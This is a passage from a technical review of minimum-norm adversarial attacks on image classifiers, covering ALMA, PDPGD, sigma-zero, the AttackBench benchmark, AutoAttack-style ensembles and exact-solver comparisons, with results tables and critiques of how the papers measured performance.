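| Network | CW 9 × 10,000 | DDN 1,000 | APGD with search | ALMA 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Trained on DDN examples | 2.69 | 2.66 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| TRADES (trained for ℓ∞) | 2.28 | 1.91 | 3.36 | 1.55 |
| CROWN-IBP (trained for ℓ∞) | – | 0.97 | 3.57 | 1.26 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 2.6% of images for the CROWN-IBP network, so it has no median perturbation size there. It succeeded on more than 99% of images for each of the other three networks. The geometric mean of the four success rates is about 40%, while the arithmetic mean is about 75%, because a single very low rate sharply reduces a geometric mean.

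APGD's medians on the last two networks were more than twice ALMA's, even though APGD eventually fooled the networks on at least 99.9% of images. Failures at moderate budgets may have misdirected the binary search, a weakness described earlier. On CROWN-IBP, however, DDN's median was 23% lower than ALMA's, with a success rate of 99.3% against ALMA's 100%.

### Where ALMA loses

In ℓ1, the penalty-based competitor is EAD, which adapts the Carlini-Wagner objective to that norm and repeats the search for up to nine penalty weights. On MNIST, ALMA with 1,000 steps had the lowest geometric mean of the median distances, at 7.16, against 7.34 for FMN and 19.19 for EAD. On CIFAR-10, FMN did slightly better than ALMA, at 3.54 against 3.69. On ImageNet, ALMA did much worse. Each cell below gives the median ℓ1 distance and the success rate.

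| ImageNet network | EAD 9 × 1,000 | FAB 1,000 | FMN 1,000 | ALMA 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.08 (100%) | 4.82 (81.0%) | 3.43 (94.5%) | 4.25 (100%) |
| Trained for ℓ2 | 55.16 (100%) | 33.58 (93.2%) | 30.52 (100%) | 40.41 (100%) |
| Trained for ℓ∞ | 6.29 (100%) | 4.33 (93.6%) | 4.16 (87.7%) | 10.33 (100%) |

Rony and colleagues attribute the lower medians of FAB and FMN to a trade-off with success rates. That explanation does not fit the results for the network trained for ℓ2, where FMN succeeded on every image and its median was still 24% below ALMA's.

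The effect of failures depends on how a paper calculates the median. Rony and colleagues take it from the robustness curve, which counts a failed image as farther away than any success, so failures can raise the median but not lower it. With 100 steps, FMN fooled the TRADES network on 50.3% of the digits and had a median ℓ1 distance of 42.02, close to the largest of its successful perturbations. With 1,000 steps, its success rate rose to 98.3% and the median fell to 8.28.

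A median calculated this way can still miss failures on the harder half of the images. On CROWN-IBP, FMN's median was 3.50 and ALMA's was 5.65, but FMN found no adversarial example for nearly 12% of the digits, while ALMA found one for all of them. Cinà and colleagues object that a median doesn't measure whether an attack keeps succeeding at larger budgets. A tester would prefer FMN here for estimating the typical distance to an error, but ALMA for finding an adversarial example for every image.

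ALMA probably struggles in ℓ1 partly because it takes ordinary gradient steps on the norm. The smallest ℓ1 perturbations usually leave most pixels unchanged, but gradient steps tend to push small changes back and forth across zero without removing them. A typical ImageNet network takes 150,528 pixel values as input, so a leftover change of 0.0001 in each would add about 15 to the ℓ1 norm, although the ℓ2 norm of these changes alone would be only about 0.04. EAD avoids these leftovers with a shrinking operation that sets small changes to exactly zero, and it did much better than ALMA on the network trained for ℓ∞.

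### PDPGD and proximal steps

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) combines this kind of shrinking with an automatic weight. It describes the attack as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to reduce a weighted sum of its norm and a misclassification loss, and the other changes the weights. The second player gives the loss more weight after a step at which the model is still correct, and less after the model makes an error. Both players move at every step, so there is no outer search for the weights.

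The first player uses a smooth loss, which has a gradient everywhere, while the second looks only at whether the model errs. The linear classifier illustrates how the weight settles. For the objective

t + c · log(1 + exp(1 − 4t)),

the minimum lies exactly on the boundary when c = 0.5. A larger c puts it beyond the boundary, where the model errs and the weight falls. With a smaller c the model stays correct and the weight rises. A fixed weight would have to be exactly right, but an adjustable one moves towards 0.5 from either side. On a deep network there is no such guarantee, and because the players optimise different functions, Matyasko and Chau can appeal only to a weaker kind of equilibrium than in an ordinary zero-sum game.

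To handle norms that have no useful gradient, the attack first takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a proximal operator. This operation replaces the perturbation δ with the point u that minimises

‖u‖ + ‖u − δ‖₂² / (2s),

where s sets the strength of the shrinking. The result is smaller than δ but stays close to it, and for the usual norms it is easy to compute:

- In ℓ1, every change moves towards zero by s, and changes smaller than s disappear. With s = 0.05, (0.30, −0.12, 0.04) becomes (0.25, −0.07, 0).
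- In ℓ2, the whole perturbation becomes shorter by s and keeps its direction.
- In ℓ∞, only the largest changes shrink, down to a common level. With s = 0.05, (0.50, 0.49) becomes (0.47, 0.47).
- In ℓ0, changes smaller than √(2s) disappear and the rest stay as they are.

Because the ℓ∞ operator reduces both changes together, it avoids the oscillation that made Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a threshold.

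Matyasko and Chau tested PDPGD on 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with three networks per dataset and four norms. PDPGD had the smallest average perturbation in 35 of the 36 cases. The exception was the ℓ1 test on an ImageNet network trained for ℓ∞, where EAD averaged 40.42 and PDPGD 47.87. The largest gains were in ℓ1 and ℓ0. On an MNIST network trained for ℓ∞, for example, PDPGD averaged 2.32 in ℓ1, against 3.48 for FAB and 6.73 for EAD.

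Those totals are based on 100 random restarts for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. A single restart on ImageNet makes the comparison with DDN fairer, since both attacks then take 1,000 steps. The table lists average ℓ2 distances, with the running time for 1,000 images in the last row.

| ImageNet network | CW 9 × 1,000 | DDN 1,000 | PDPGD, one restart | PDPGD, ten restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
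| Standard | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Trained for ℓ∞ | 2.34 | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| Trained for ℓ2 | 3.65 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| Time | 10.1 h | 1.0 h | 1.4 h | 8.1 h |

With the same number of steps, PDPGD's advantage over DDN was at most 5%, and on the last network it had none. Adjusting the weight automatically took much less time than the Carlini-Wagner search, but it gave only slightly smaller perturbations than an adjustable budget.

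Matyasko and Chau also compared accuracy at five budgets per network. PDPGD reduced average accuracy the most in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and norm. The exception was ℓ∞ on ImageNet, where projected gradient descent reduced average accuracy to 27.39% and PDPGD to 27.54%. Projected gradient descent, the fixed-budget attack, only had to find a perturbation within each budget, not the smallest one.

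Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, object to the optimiser behind PDPGD because it rescales each pixel's gradient step but does not apply the same scaling in the proximal operator. Even on a convex problem, such a method can converge to a point that is not the solution. The good results above suggest that the mismatch does little harm in practice, though it may reduce accuracy somewhat.

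### When there are many constraints

An attack on a classifier has to satisfy one condition, but a segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attack on a street scene of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has more than two million conditions. The Carlini-Wagner attack finds one weight by binary search, which does not extend to millions of separate weights. The 2022 segmentation attack extends ALMA by giving each pixel its own multiplier. The attack counts as successful when 99% of the pixels have a wrong label. It gradually drops the most resistant 1%, because their multipliers would otherwise keep growing and enlarge the perturbation. On the street scenes, its average ℓ∞ distance was below 1/255 for every model tested.

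Tabular data raise a different difficulty. A loan application has to remain consistent after the attack, for example in how its debt, income and debt-to-income ratio relate. Projection onto a ball is easy, but there is generally no simple formula for the nearest point that satisfies several nonlinear relations. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, therefore give each relation its own multiplier λ and penalty parameter ρ. If a relation requires g ≤ b, the update is

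λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(g − b)).

If the multiplier λ is 0.2 and ρ is 1, a value 0.3 above the limit raises λ to 0.5. A value 0.1 below the limit lowers λ to 0.1, and a value 0.5 below sets it to zero. Misclassification is another condition with its own multiplier.

Nishad and colleagues compared this attack, CAP, with MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that accounts for the same relations, and with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), which does not. They counted an attack as successful if the model made an error, every relation held and the ℓ2 distance was at most 0.4. In the longer runs, MoEvA2 also had a population ten times as large.

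| Data | CAP, 300 steps | MoEvA2, 300 steps | PGD, 300 steps | CAP, 625 steps | MoEvA2, 625 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 45.2% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 56.6% | 69.4% |
| Network intrusion | 83.8% | 63.4% | 2.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| Medical devices | 97.8% | 95.2% | 12.6% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Water treatment | 91.2% | 89.0% | 32.8% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Water distribution | 25.6% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

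CAP performed best in all five short comparisons. In the longer ones, MoEvA2 did better on loans and network intrusion, but each of its steps took about six times as long on loans and at least 70 times as long on the other data.

CAP can also search for one perturbation that works for many inputs. On unseen network traffic from medical devices, its shared perturbation succeeded 75.4% of the time, against 35.1% for the best competitor. On loan data, it succeeded 2.9% of the time, and both competitors never succeeded.

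PGD did poorly because it ignored the relations, so its results are not evidence against budgets. CAP also had to stay within a limit of 0.4, and the results are success rates within that limit, so they do not show which method finds the smallest perturbation. On the two water datasets, the only relation was a linear one learned from normal readings. Projecting onto a linear inequality is simple, so a budget method that did this would have been a natural method to compare.

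### What is left to tune

Automatic weights remove the need to search for a weight for every image, which is the part of tuning a penalty attack that takes the most computation. The best Carlini-Wagner weight varies widely between images, but ALMA starts every image on all ten networks with a multiplier of 1. Only two of its settings changed between experiments. The amount of averaging depended on the number of steps, and the length of the first step depended on the norm.

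Rony and colleagues recommend a first step of about a tenth of the expected distance, so choosing it requires a rough estimate of that distance. In ℓ1 they used 0.5 throughout, but ALMA's median distances ranged from 1.02 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 40.41 on the ImageNet network trained for ℓ2, so the first step was about half the final distance in one case and an eightieth in the other. On that ImageNet network, the median fell from 61.37 to 40.41 when the number of steps rose from 100 to 1,000, so the short run was far from finished. A longer first step might have helped.

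The other attacks needed more adjustment. Matyasko and Chau chose PDPGD's learning rate from three values for each network and norm, but ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD only at a learning rate of 0.01, which may have widened PDPGD's lead over them. Nishad and colleagues set CAP's step size by cross-validation. On three of their five datasets, they also kept the penalty parameter at 1, which switched off its automatic growth, so only the multipliers adapted.

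Most of this tuning happens once per norm, dataset or network, so the effort does not grow with the number of images. Budget methods have similar settings. DDN needs a starting ε and a rate of change, and Matyasko and Chau tuned both. FMN estimates its own starting budget, so it avoids the guess that ALMA's first step requires.

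## Benchmarks that give every method the same number of queries

The experiments described so far differ in their networks, step limits and tuning, and in most of them the researchers' own attack did best. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench (AAAI 2025) to remove these differences. It gives 102 implementations of 20 attacks the same test and the same number of queries per image.

### How the test works

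The CIFAR-10 part uses five networks that differ on purpose:

- an undefended network
- a certified one, whose training makes it possible to prove that some perturbations cannot fool it
- a calibrated one, trained to be unsure of its answer on perturbed images
- an obfuscated one, whose unusual activation function hides useful gradients
- one adversarially trained with extra, artificially generated images

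The ImageNet part uses one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones. The attacks run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images.

Each attack may use 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example from the whole run, which helps attacks whose code returns only the last one.

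Fixed-budget attacks need a search over ε to find the smallest perturbation. Cinà and colleagues split the query limit into ten runs of about 100 steps each. The first ℓ2 run uses ε = 1. If an image needs a perturbation of size 0.1, a perfect attack succeeds at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and fails at 0.0625. The remaining five runs narrow the range between 0.0625 and 0.125 to a width of about 0.002.

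All other settings stay at each library's defaults, except that the Carlini-Wagner attack's search over c must fit within the 2,000 passes. The results therefore measure how well untuned attacks perform, which may be well short of what their formulations can achieve. They also cover only untargeted attacks on image classifiers. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but their breakdown of 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 on four ImageNet networks adds up to 650.

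### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found. These distances form a reference robustness curve, and an attack's score on a network is

(A · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A · ε₀ − area under the reference curve).

Here A is the network's accuracy on unperturbed images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best distance on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. The final score is the average over the networks, usually written as a percentage.

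Suppose a network classifies four images correctly and the pool contains two attacks.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | fails | 0.8 |

The reference curve reaches zero at ε₀ = 0.8. The area under each curve is the average distance, with a failure counted as 0.8. The areas are 0.5 for A, 0.475 for B and 0.45 for the reference. Attack A therefore scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.45), or 86%, and attack B scores (0.8 − 0.475)/(0.8 − 0.45), or 93%. B's failure on the fourth image does not lower its score, because that image determines ε₀, the distance counted for a failure.

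One very resistant image can also raise all the scores towards 100%. If the fourth distance were 8 instead of 0.8, A would score 99.1% and B 99.6%, even though their perturbations on the other images would not change. A gap of one or two points can therefore reflect a considerable difference in distance, and scores from different norms or datasets are not comparable.

The optimum is only the best result among the attacks tested. If a third attack fooled the first image at 0.1, A's score would fall to 80% and B's to 87%. If every attack missed a nearby adversarial example, the scores would not reflect it. Researchers can add new attacks without rerunning the old ones, and Cinà and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard for this purpose.

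Some scores in the appendix do not fit the definition. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Torchattacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward pass. Its 5.2% success rate must come from images that the network already misclassified, so its score should be zero, but Cinà and colleagues list it as 66.2 in ℓ2. Scores may therefore be too high for implementations that often fail, but should be unaffected for those with success rates near 100%.

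### Results by norm

The next table compares the best attack that uses a distance budget with the best attack that weighs distance against misclassification. APGDt is a version of APGD that tries several target classes and keeps the best result. PDGD is Matyasko and Chau's primal-dual attack without the proximal step. σ-zero is an ℓ0 attack from the paper of the same name (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024).

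| Norm | Dataset | Best with a budget | Best with a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | CIFAR-10 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 98.4 |
| ℓ0 | ImageNet | FMN, 87.5 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 | APGD, 90.9 | PDPGD, 93.2 |
| ℓ1 | ImageNet | APGD, 98.0 | PDPGD, 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | PDGD, 91.7 |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | DDN, 98.6 | none in the top five |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | APGDt, 97.6 | PDPGD, 90.8 |
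| ℓ∞ | ImageNet | APGDt, 99.2 | PDPGD, 98.2 |

Budget methods lead in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, a weighted method leads clearly in ℓ0, and in ℓ1 the order depends on the dataset. Most gaps are small, except for the weighted method's lead of 12 to 13 points in ℓ0 and the budget methods' lead of 7 points in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, where APGD itself scored 97.5. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD did slightly better than PDPGD but took about three times as much computing time, partly because of the search over ε.

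The scores behind these averages differ widely between networks. The table below gives the ℓ2 scores on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) scores are for the implementation in Adversarial Library, Rony and Ben Ayed's collection of attacks.

| Network | DDN | APGD | PDGD | ALMA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 96.0 |
| Certified | 88.7 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 58.2 |
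| Calibrated | 97.9 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| Obfuscated | 83.2 | 92.8 | 84.0 | 37.6 | 79.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 96.6 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Average | 92.9 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 76.0 | 81.8 |

ALMA beat the other four attacks on the undefended and adversarially trained networks, but its average is the lowest because it did badly on the calibrated and obfuscated ones. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how many unusual networks the testers include. The Carlini-Wagner attack was only about two points behind DDN on those first two networks, and more than half of its total deficit comes from the certified network. In ALMA's experiments, it had also failed on most handwritten digits against this kind of training (CROWN-IBP).

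In ℓ∞, the Carlini-Wagner attack was among the worst on CIFAR-10. Its average score was 62.5 for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version and 63.0 for the Adversarial Library version. The Adversarial Library version scored 94.9 on the adversarially trained network but only 0.6 on the calibrated one. It fooled the calibrated network on every image, so its perturbations there must have been about ε₀ or larger.

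### σ-zero: a penalty without a weight to tune

The ℓ0 norm stays constant under small adjustments, so it has no useful gradient. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation and minimises

g(x + δ) + (1/d) · Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where d is the number of input values and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a changed value, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.003 as 0.01. The loss g is the margin loss on raw scores, plus 1 while the model is still correct.

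This is a penalty objective with a fixed weight. In the convention used here, c equals d, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The extra 1 makes the penalty exact for every image and network. The distance term is always below 1, so every successful input totals less than 1 and every unsuccessful one totals at least 1. However, the extra 1 has no gradient, so it does not guide the search.

Each step of the attack works as follows:

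1. Compute the gradient of the objective and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the pixels to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero.
4. Reduce the step size along a cosine curve.
5. Raise τ if the model errs and lower it if the model is correct.

Rescaling the gradient helps explain why the weight on the distance term needs no tuning. Once the model misclassifies the input, the margin loss is flat, so only the distance term has a gradient. Rescaling cancels that term's factor of 1/d, so a small weight doesn't slow the attack as it removes changes. Cinà and colleagues contrast this with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has to search over c.

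The threshold τ follows the same rule as the budget in DDN, but it does not limit how many values may change, so σ-zero remains a penalty method. The penalty is not enough by itself. Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack in turn and found that the smooth norm leads the search to change every input value slightly. The threshold removes these small changes.

On a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with extra data, σ-zero changed a median of 11 of the 3,072 values, compared with 26 for FMN, 63 for PDPGD and 90 for EAD. On a robust ImageNet transformer, the median was 23 for σ-zero and 58 for FMN. The attack that came closest to σ-zero was the boundary-following attack from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, started from an image that the model already misclassified. It changed a median of 16 values on the CIFAR-10 network, but on one ImageNet network it took 205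 seconds per image, compared with less than 3 for σ-zero.

σ-zero also did better than attacks designed for a fixed number of changes in 17 of 18 configurations. With at most 100 changed values on the ImageNet transformer, it succeeded on 78.8% of images, while the best fixed-budget attack reached 66.3%. That margin came from an attack that weighs size against success, in a test that only required staying within a budget.

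PDPGD also uses a weight, but in ℓ0 it scored only 39.3 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench, far below FMN. PDPGD's smooth replacement for the norm does not set the smallest changes exactly to zero, which Cinà and colleagues consider a weakness. In ℓ0, how a method treats very small changes seems to matter more than whether it uses a weight or a budget.

AttackBench and σ-zero share three authors, and the AttackBench team includes designers of DDN, FMN and ALMA. ALMA's low average in ℓ2 suggests that this overlap did not affect the results much.

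### The same attack in different libraries

Scores can differ more between versions of one attack than between the best budget and penalty methods. The table gives average scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, ℓ1 | original code, 90.9 | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 25.6 |
| APGD, ℓ2 | original code, 92.9 | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 71.5 |
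| FMN, ℓ2 | Adversarial Library, 90.8 | Foolbox, 53.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | Adversarial Library, 81.8 | Torchattacks, 64.8 |

Cinà and colleagues trace the collapse of APGD in ℓ1 to one default setting in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which starts the attack from five random points at each ε, while the original code uses one. Five full runs of 100 steps at the first ε use 1,000 passes, half of the total allowed, so the search ends before it reaches small values of ε. Without a query limit, the extra starting points would probably have helped.

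The Torchattacks version of the Carlini-Wagner attack always succeeded on the undefended network but scored only 65.3, which means its perturbations were often much larger than necessary. On the adversarially trained network, it failed on 27% of images. Its use of a single weight for every image would explain both results. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version computes the gradients of the two competing scores separately, so it uses about three backward passes for each forward pass and completes only about 480 forward passes within the limit.

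The loss function may explain another gap, between two versions of APGD. Cinà and colleagues report that on ImageNet the Adversarial Library version scored 95.9 in ℓ2 and 97.0 in ℓ∞, while the original scored 36.2 and 39.1. They note that the original used cross-entropy and the library version used the scaled lead of the correct class. The loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the original did at least as well in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. Their results table also lists the two versions as similar in ℓ2 on ImageNet.

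Some failures came from software bugs. Foolbox's FMN could crash in ℓ0, and the original boundary-following attack stopped if any image in a batch lacked a misclassified starting point. In the σ-zero experiments on one CIFAR-10 network, the boundary-following attack succeeded on 14.7% of images with its usual start and on all of them when it started from an already misclassified image. The AttackBench team warns on its website that incorrect evaluations may have inflated published results.

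### What the best attacks share

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the top attacks normalise the gradient or project it linearly, so the length of a step does not depend on the size of the gradient. None of the first-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. Only a few of the top attacks use momentum or Adam.

These features occur in both families. A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently do best. Two weigh distance against misclassification and two use a budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally runs Adam with a fixed learning rate, so its lower scores may be due as much to its step rule as to its penalty. AttackBench cannot separate the two effects, because it too compares complete attacks.

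### AutoAttack and ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

No single attack reached a score of 100%, so a combination should give smaller distances. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with APGD. It runs four attacks in turn at one fixed ε: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the scaled lead, FAB, and Square, a random search that uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed. RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard of defences, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

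In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built an alternative from minimum-norm attacks. Their pool contains FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adjusts ε during a single run, as FMN does. A greedy algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and, at each stage, gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average optimality score most per extra query. It can also add random restarts and runs aimed at particular classes. Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, where the average scores differed by less than 0.4 points.

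The allocations show how much each formulation contributes when the two are combined. The table lists the total queries per image for each family, counting σ-zero as a weighted attack.

| Norm | 4,000 in total: weighted | 4,000 in total: budget | 12,000 in total: weighted | 12,000 in total: budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3,800 | 200 | 11,700 | 300 |
| ℓ1 | 800 | 3,200 | 2,700 | 9,300 |
| ℓ2 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
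| ℓ∞ | 0 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 8,500 |

In ℓ2, the algorithm gave ALMA its full 1,000 queries even in the smallest ensemble and never chose DDN, which tied for first in AttackBench on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that ALMA does especially well on adversarially trained networks, which make up most of this collection. Another is that DDN may find much the same perturbations as the other attacks, while an ensemble gains most from an attack that succeeds where the others do poorly. The larger ensembles in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ all use both families, so neither family makes the other redundant.

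### Success at a fixed ε

Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on whole robustness curves and on accuracy at the single ε customary for each norm. To draw AutoAttack's curve for each network, they ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. The table counts the test networks, out of 13, on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 | Fixed ε, 4,000 | Fixed ε, 12,000 |
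|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

AutoAttack has an advantage at the fixed ε because the minimum-norm ensembles aim for small distances in general. In ℓ∞ it did better on most networks, but the average difference at 12,000 queries was only 0.2 percentage points. In ℓ2 the ensembles did better even at AutoAttack's own ε. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified, while the ensembles left 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000.

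The query counts are harder to compare. AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on the test networks, depending on how many images it failed to fool. These averages are consistent with about 200 queries for an easily fooled image and nearly 9,800 for one that withstands all four attacks. On the ImageNet network above, AutoAttack averaged 2,204 queries, fewer than the smallest ensemble, but it probably used more than twice as many as that ensemble on the images it failed to fool. The ensemble's queries also cover the whole curve, while AutoAttack has to run again for each new ε. The query limits do not include the large set of earlier runs needed to choose the ensembles.

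The success rate at a single ε can be a poor guide to which attack finds smaller perturbations. In the σ-zero experiments on one handwritten-digit network, the sparse attack VFGA fooled the network on 43.6% of images with at most 24 changed pixels, compared with 35.9% for FMN. With at most 50 changed pixels, VFGA reached 82.4% and FMN 93.7%.

The ranking of defences also depends on ε. Besides the ℓ2 changes described earlier, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in ℓ∞. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, one network classified 70.3% of images correctly at ε = 0.5 under the largest ensemble, while a network trained against three norms classified 58.9%. But the area under the second network's curve was about 1.5% larger, so fooling it took a slightly larger perturbation on average.

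A tester comparing two defences can also save queries by looking at whole curves. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new one without running the remaining 8,000, which could only lower its curve further. Scionis and colleagues show such a case in ℓ∞. But their attacks all rely on gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could appear stronger than it is. AutoAttack's random search offers some protection against that error.

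## Comparison with the true smallest perturbation

AttackBench's reference distances are only upper bounds on the smallest perturbations, because every attack in the pool may have missed a closer adversarial example. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that verification methods provide lower bounds. On a small network, an exact solver can make the two bounds equal.

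### How an exact solver works

Consider a network with a single input pixel. Changing the pixel by s gives the correct class a lead of

1 − 2s − 14 · ReLU(−s − 0.1).

Brightening the pixel lowers the lead steadily until it reaches zero at s = 0.5. Darkening the pixel first raises the lead, to 1.2 at s = −0.1, where the ReLU unit switches on. The lead then drops steeply and reaches zero at s = −0.2. The smallest perturbation therefore has size 0.2, but gradient descent on the lead from the original image moves towards s = 0.5.

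An exact solver treats "unit off" and "unit on" as separate cases. The network is linear in each, so the nearest error is easy to find: 0.5 with the unit off and 0.2 with it on. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, extend this to whole networks with their solver MIPVerify. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

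y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a),

where a must be 0 or 1. With a = 0 the constraints force y = 0, and with a = 1 they force y = z. The solver then minimises the norm of the perturbation subject to these constraints and to the model making an error.

With *n* undecided units there are up to 2ⁿ cases, but the solver can rule out many of them at once. It lets *a* take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance. If that bound exceeds the distance of a known adversarial example, none of the cases it covers can contain a closer one. But *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within ε is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast for every network and input.

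Some solvers only determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given ε, so the tester has to bisect to find the smallest perturbation. In the one-pixel network, starting from the known error at 0.5, nine solver runs narrow the range to less than 0.001. Testers run the same search with projected gradient descent (PGD), but unlike with PGD, a negative result from the solver proves that no adversarial example exists within ε.

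### The penalty attack on a small digit network

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, used this bisection to measure the error of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They targeted all nine wrong labels for each of ten MNIST images. Their network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and they also tested a copy with Mądry's adversarial training. The solver, Reluplex, started from the attack's result and stopped once the remaining range was at most 0.001. The table covers only the cases that finished.

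| Network and norm | Finished | Attack's mean | Exact mean | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The percentages cannot be calculated from the means, which differ by only 1.2% in the last row. Carlini and colleagues appear to have averaged the percentage improvements from each case, which gives small perturbations as much weight as large ones. For example, reductions from 10 to 9.9 and from 0.5 to 0.4 average 10.5%, although the mean distance falls by only 1.9%.

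The percentages also seem to be reductions from the attack's distance, not the excess over the minimum. The paper concludes that the attack is within 6.6% to 13% of optimal, which matches reductions of 6.2% and 11.6% recalculated as percentages of the exact distance. On that reading, the penalty attack's perturbations were on average about 13% larger than necessary in ℓ∞ and 7% in ℓ1. The ℓ1 figure comes only from the adversarially trained network, because Carlini and colleagues excluded the standard network's six finished cases as too few.

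The cases the solver finished may not be typical. On the standard network in ℓ∞, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 in those cases, but about 0.078 in the cases where the solver timed out. The solver was even slower in ℓ1, because encoding the absolute change of each pixel added 784 ReLU units to a network with fewer than 100.

Individual errors were often much larger than the average, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact ℓ∞ distances were 21% to 47% lower, depending on the target. When the attack did badly for one target, it often did badly for other targets of the same image.

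In the most extreme cases, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem as in the one-pixel network. Gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a worse local minimum. When it started a small step from the original image towards the exact solution, it reached that solution much more often. Random steps helped little. One likely reason is that a random direction in 784 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction (the cosine of the angle is typically about 1/28), so a random step makes hardly any progress towards the right region.

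The attack was more accurate for comparing the two networks. On the 35 ℓ∞ cases that the solver finished for both, adversarial training raised the exact mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, while the distances found by the attack rose by a factor of 4.3. The study did not test a budget attack against the exact distances, so it cannot show whether one would have come closer.

### What a fixed budget misses

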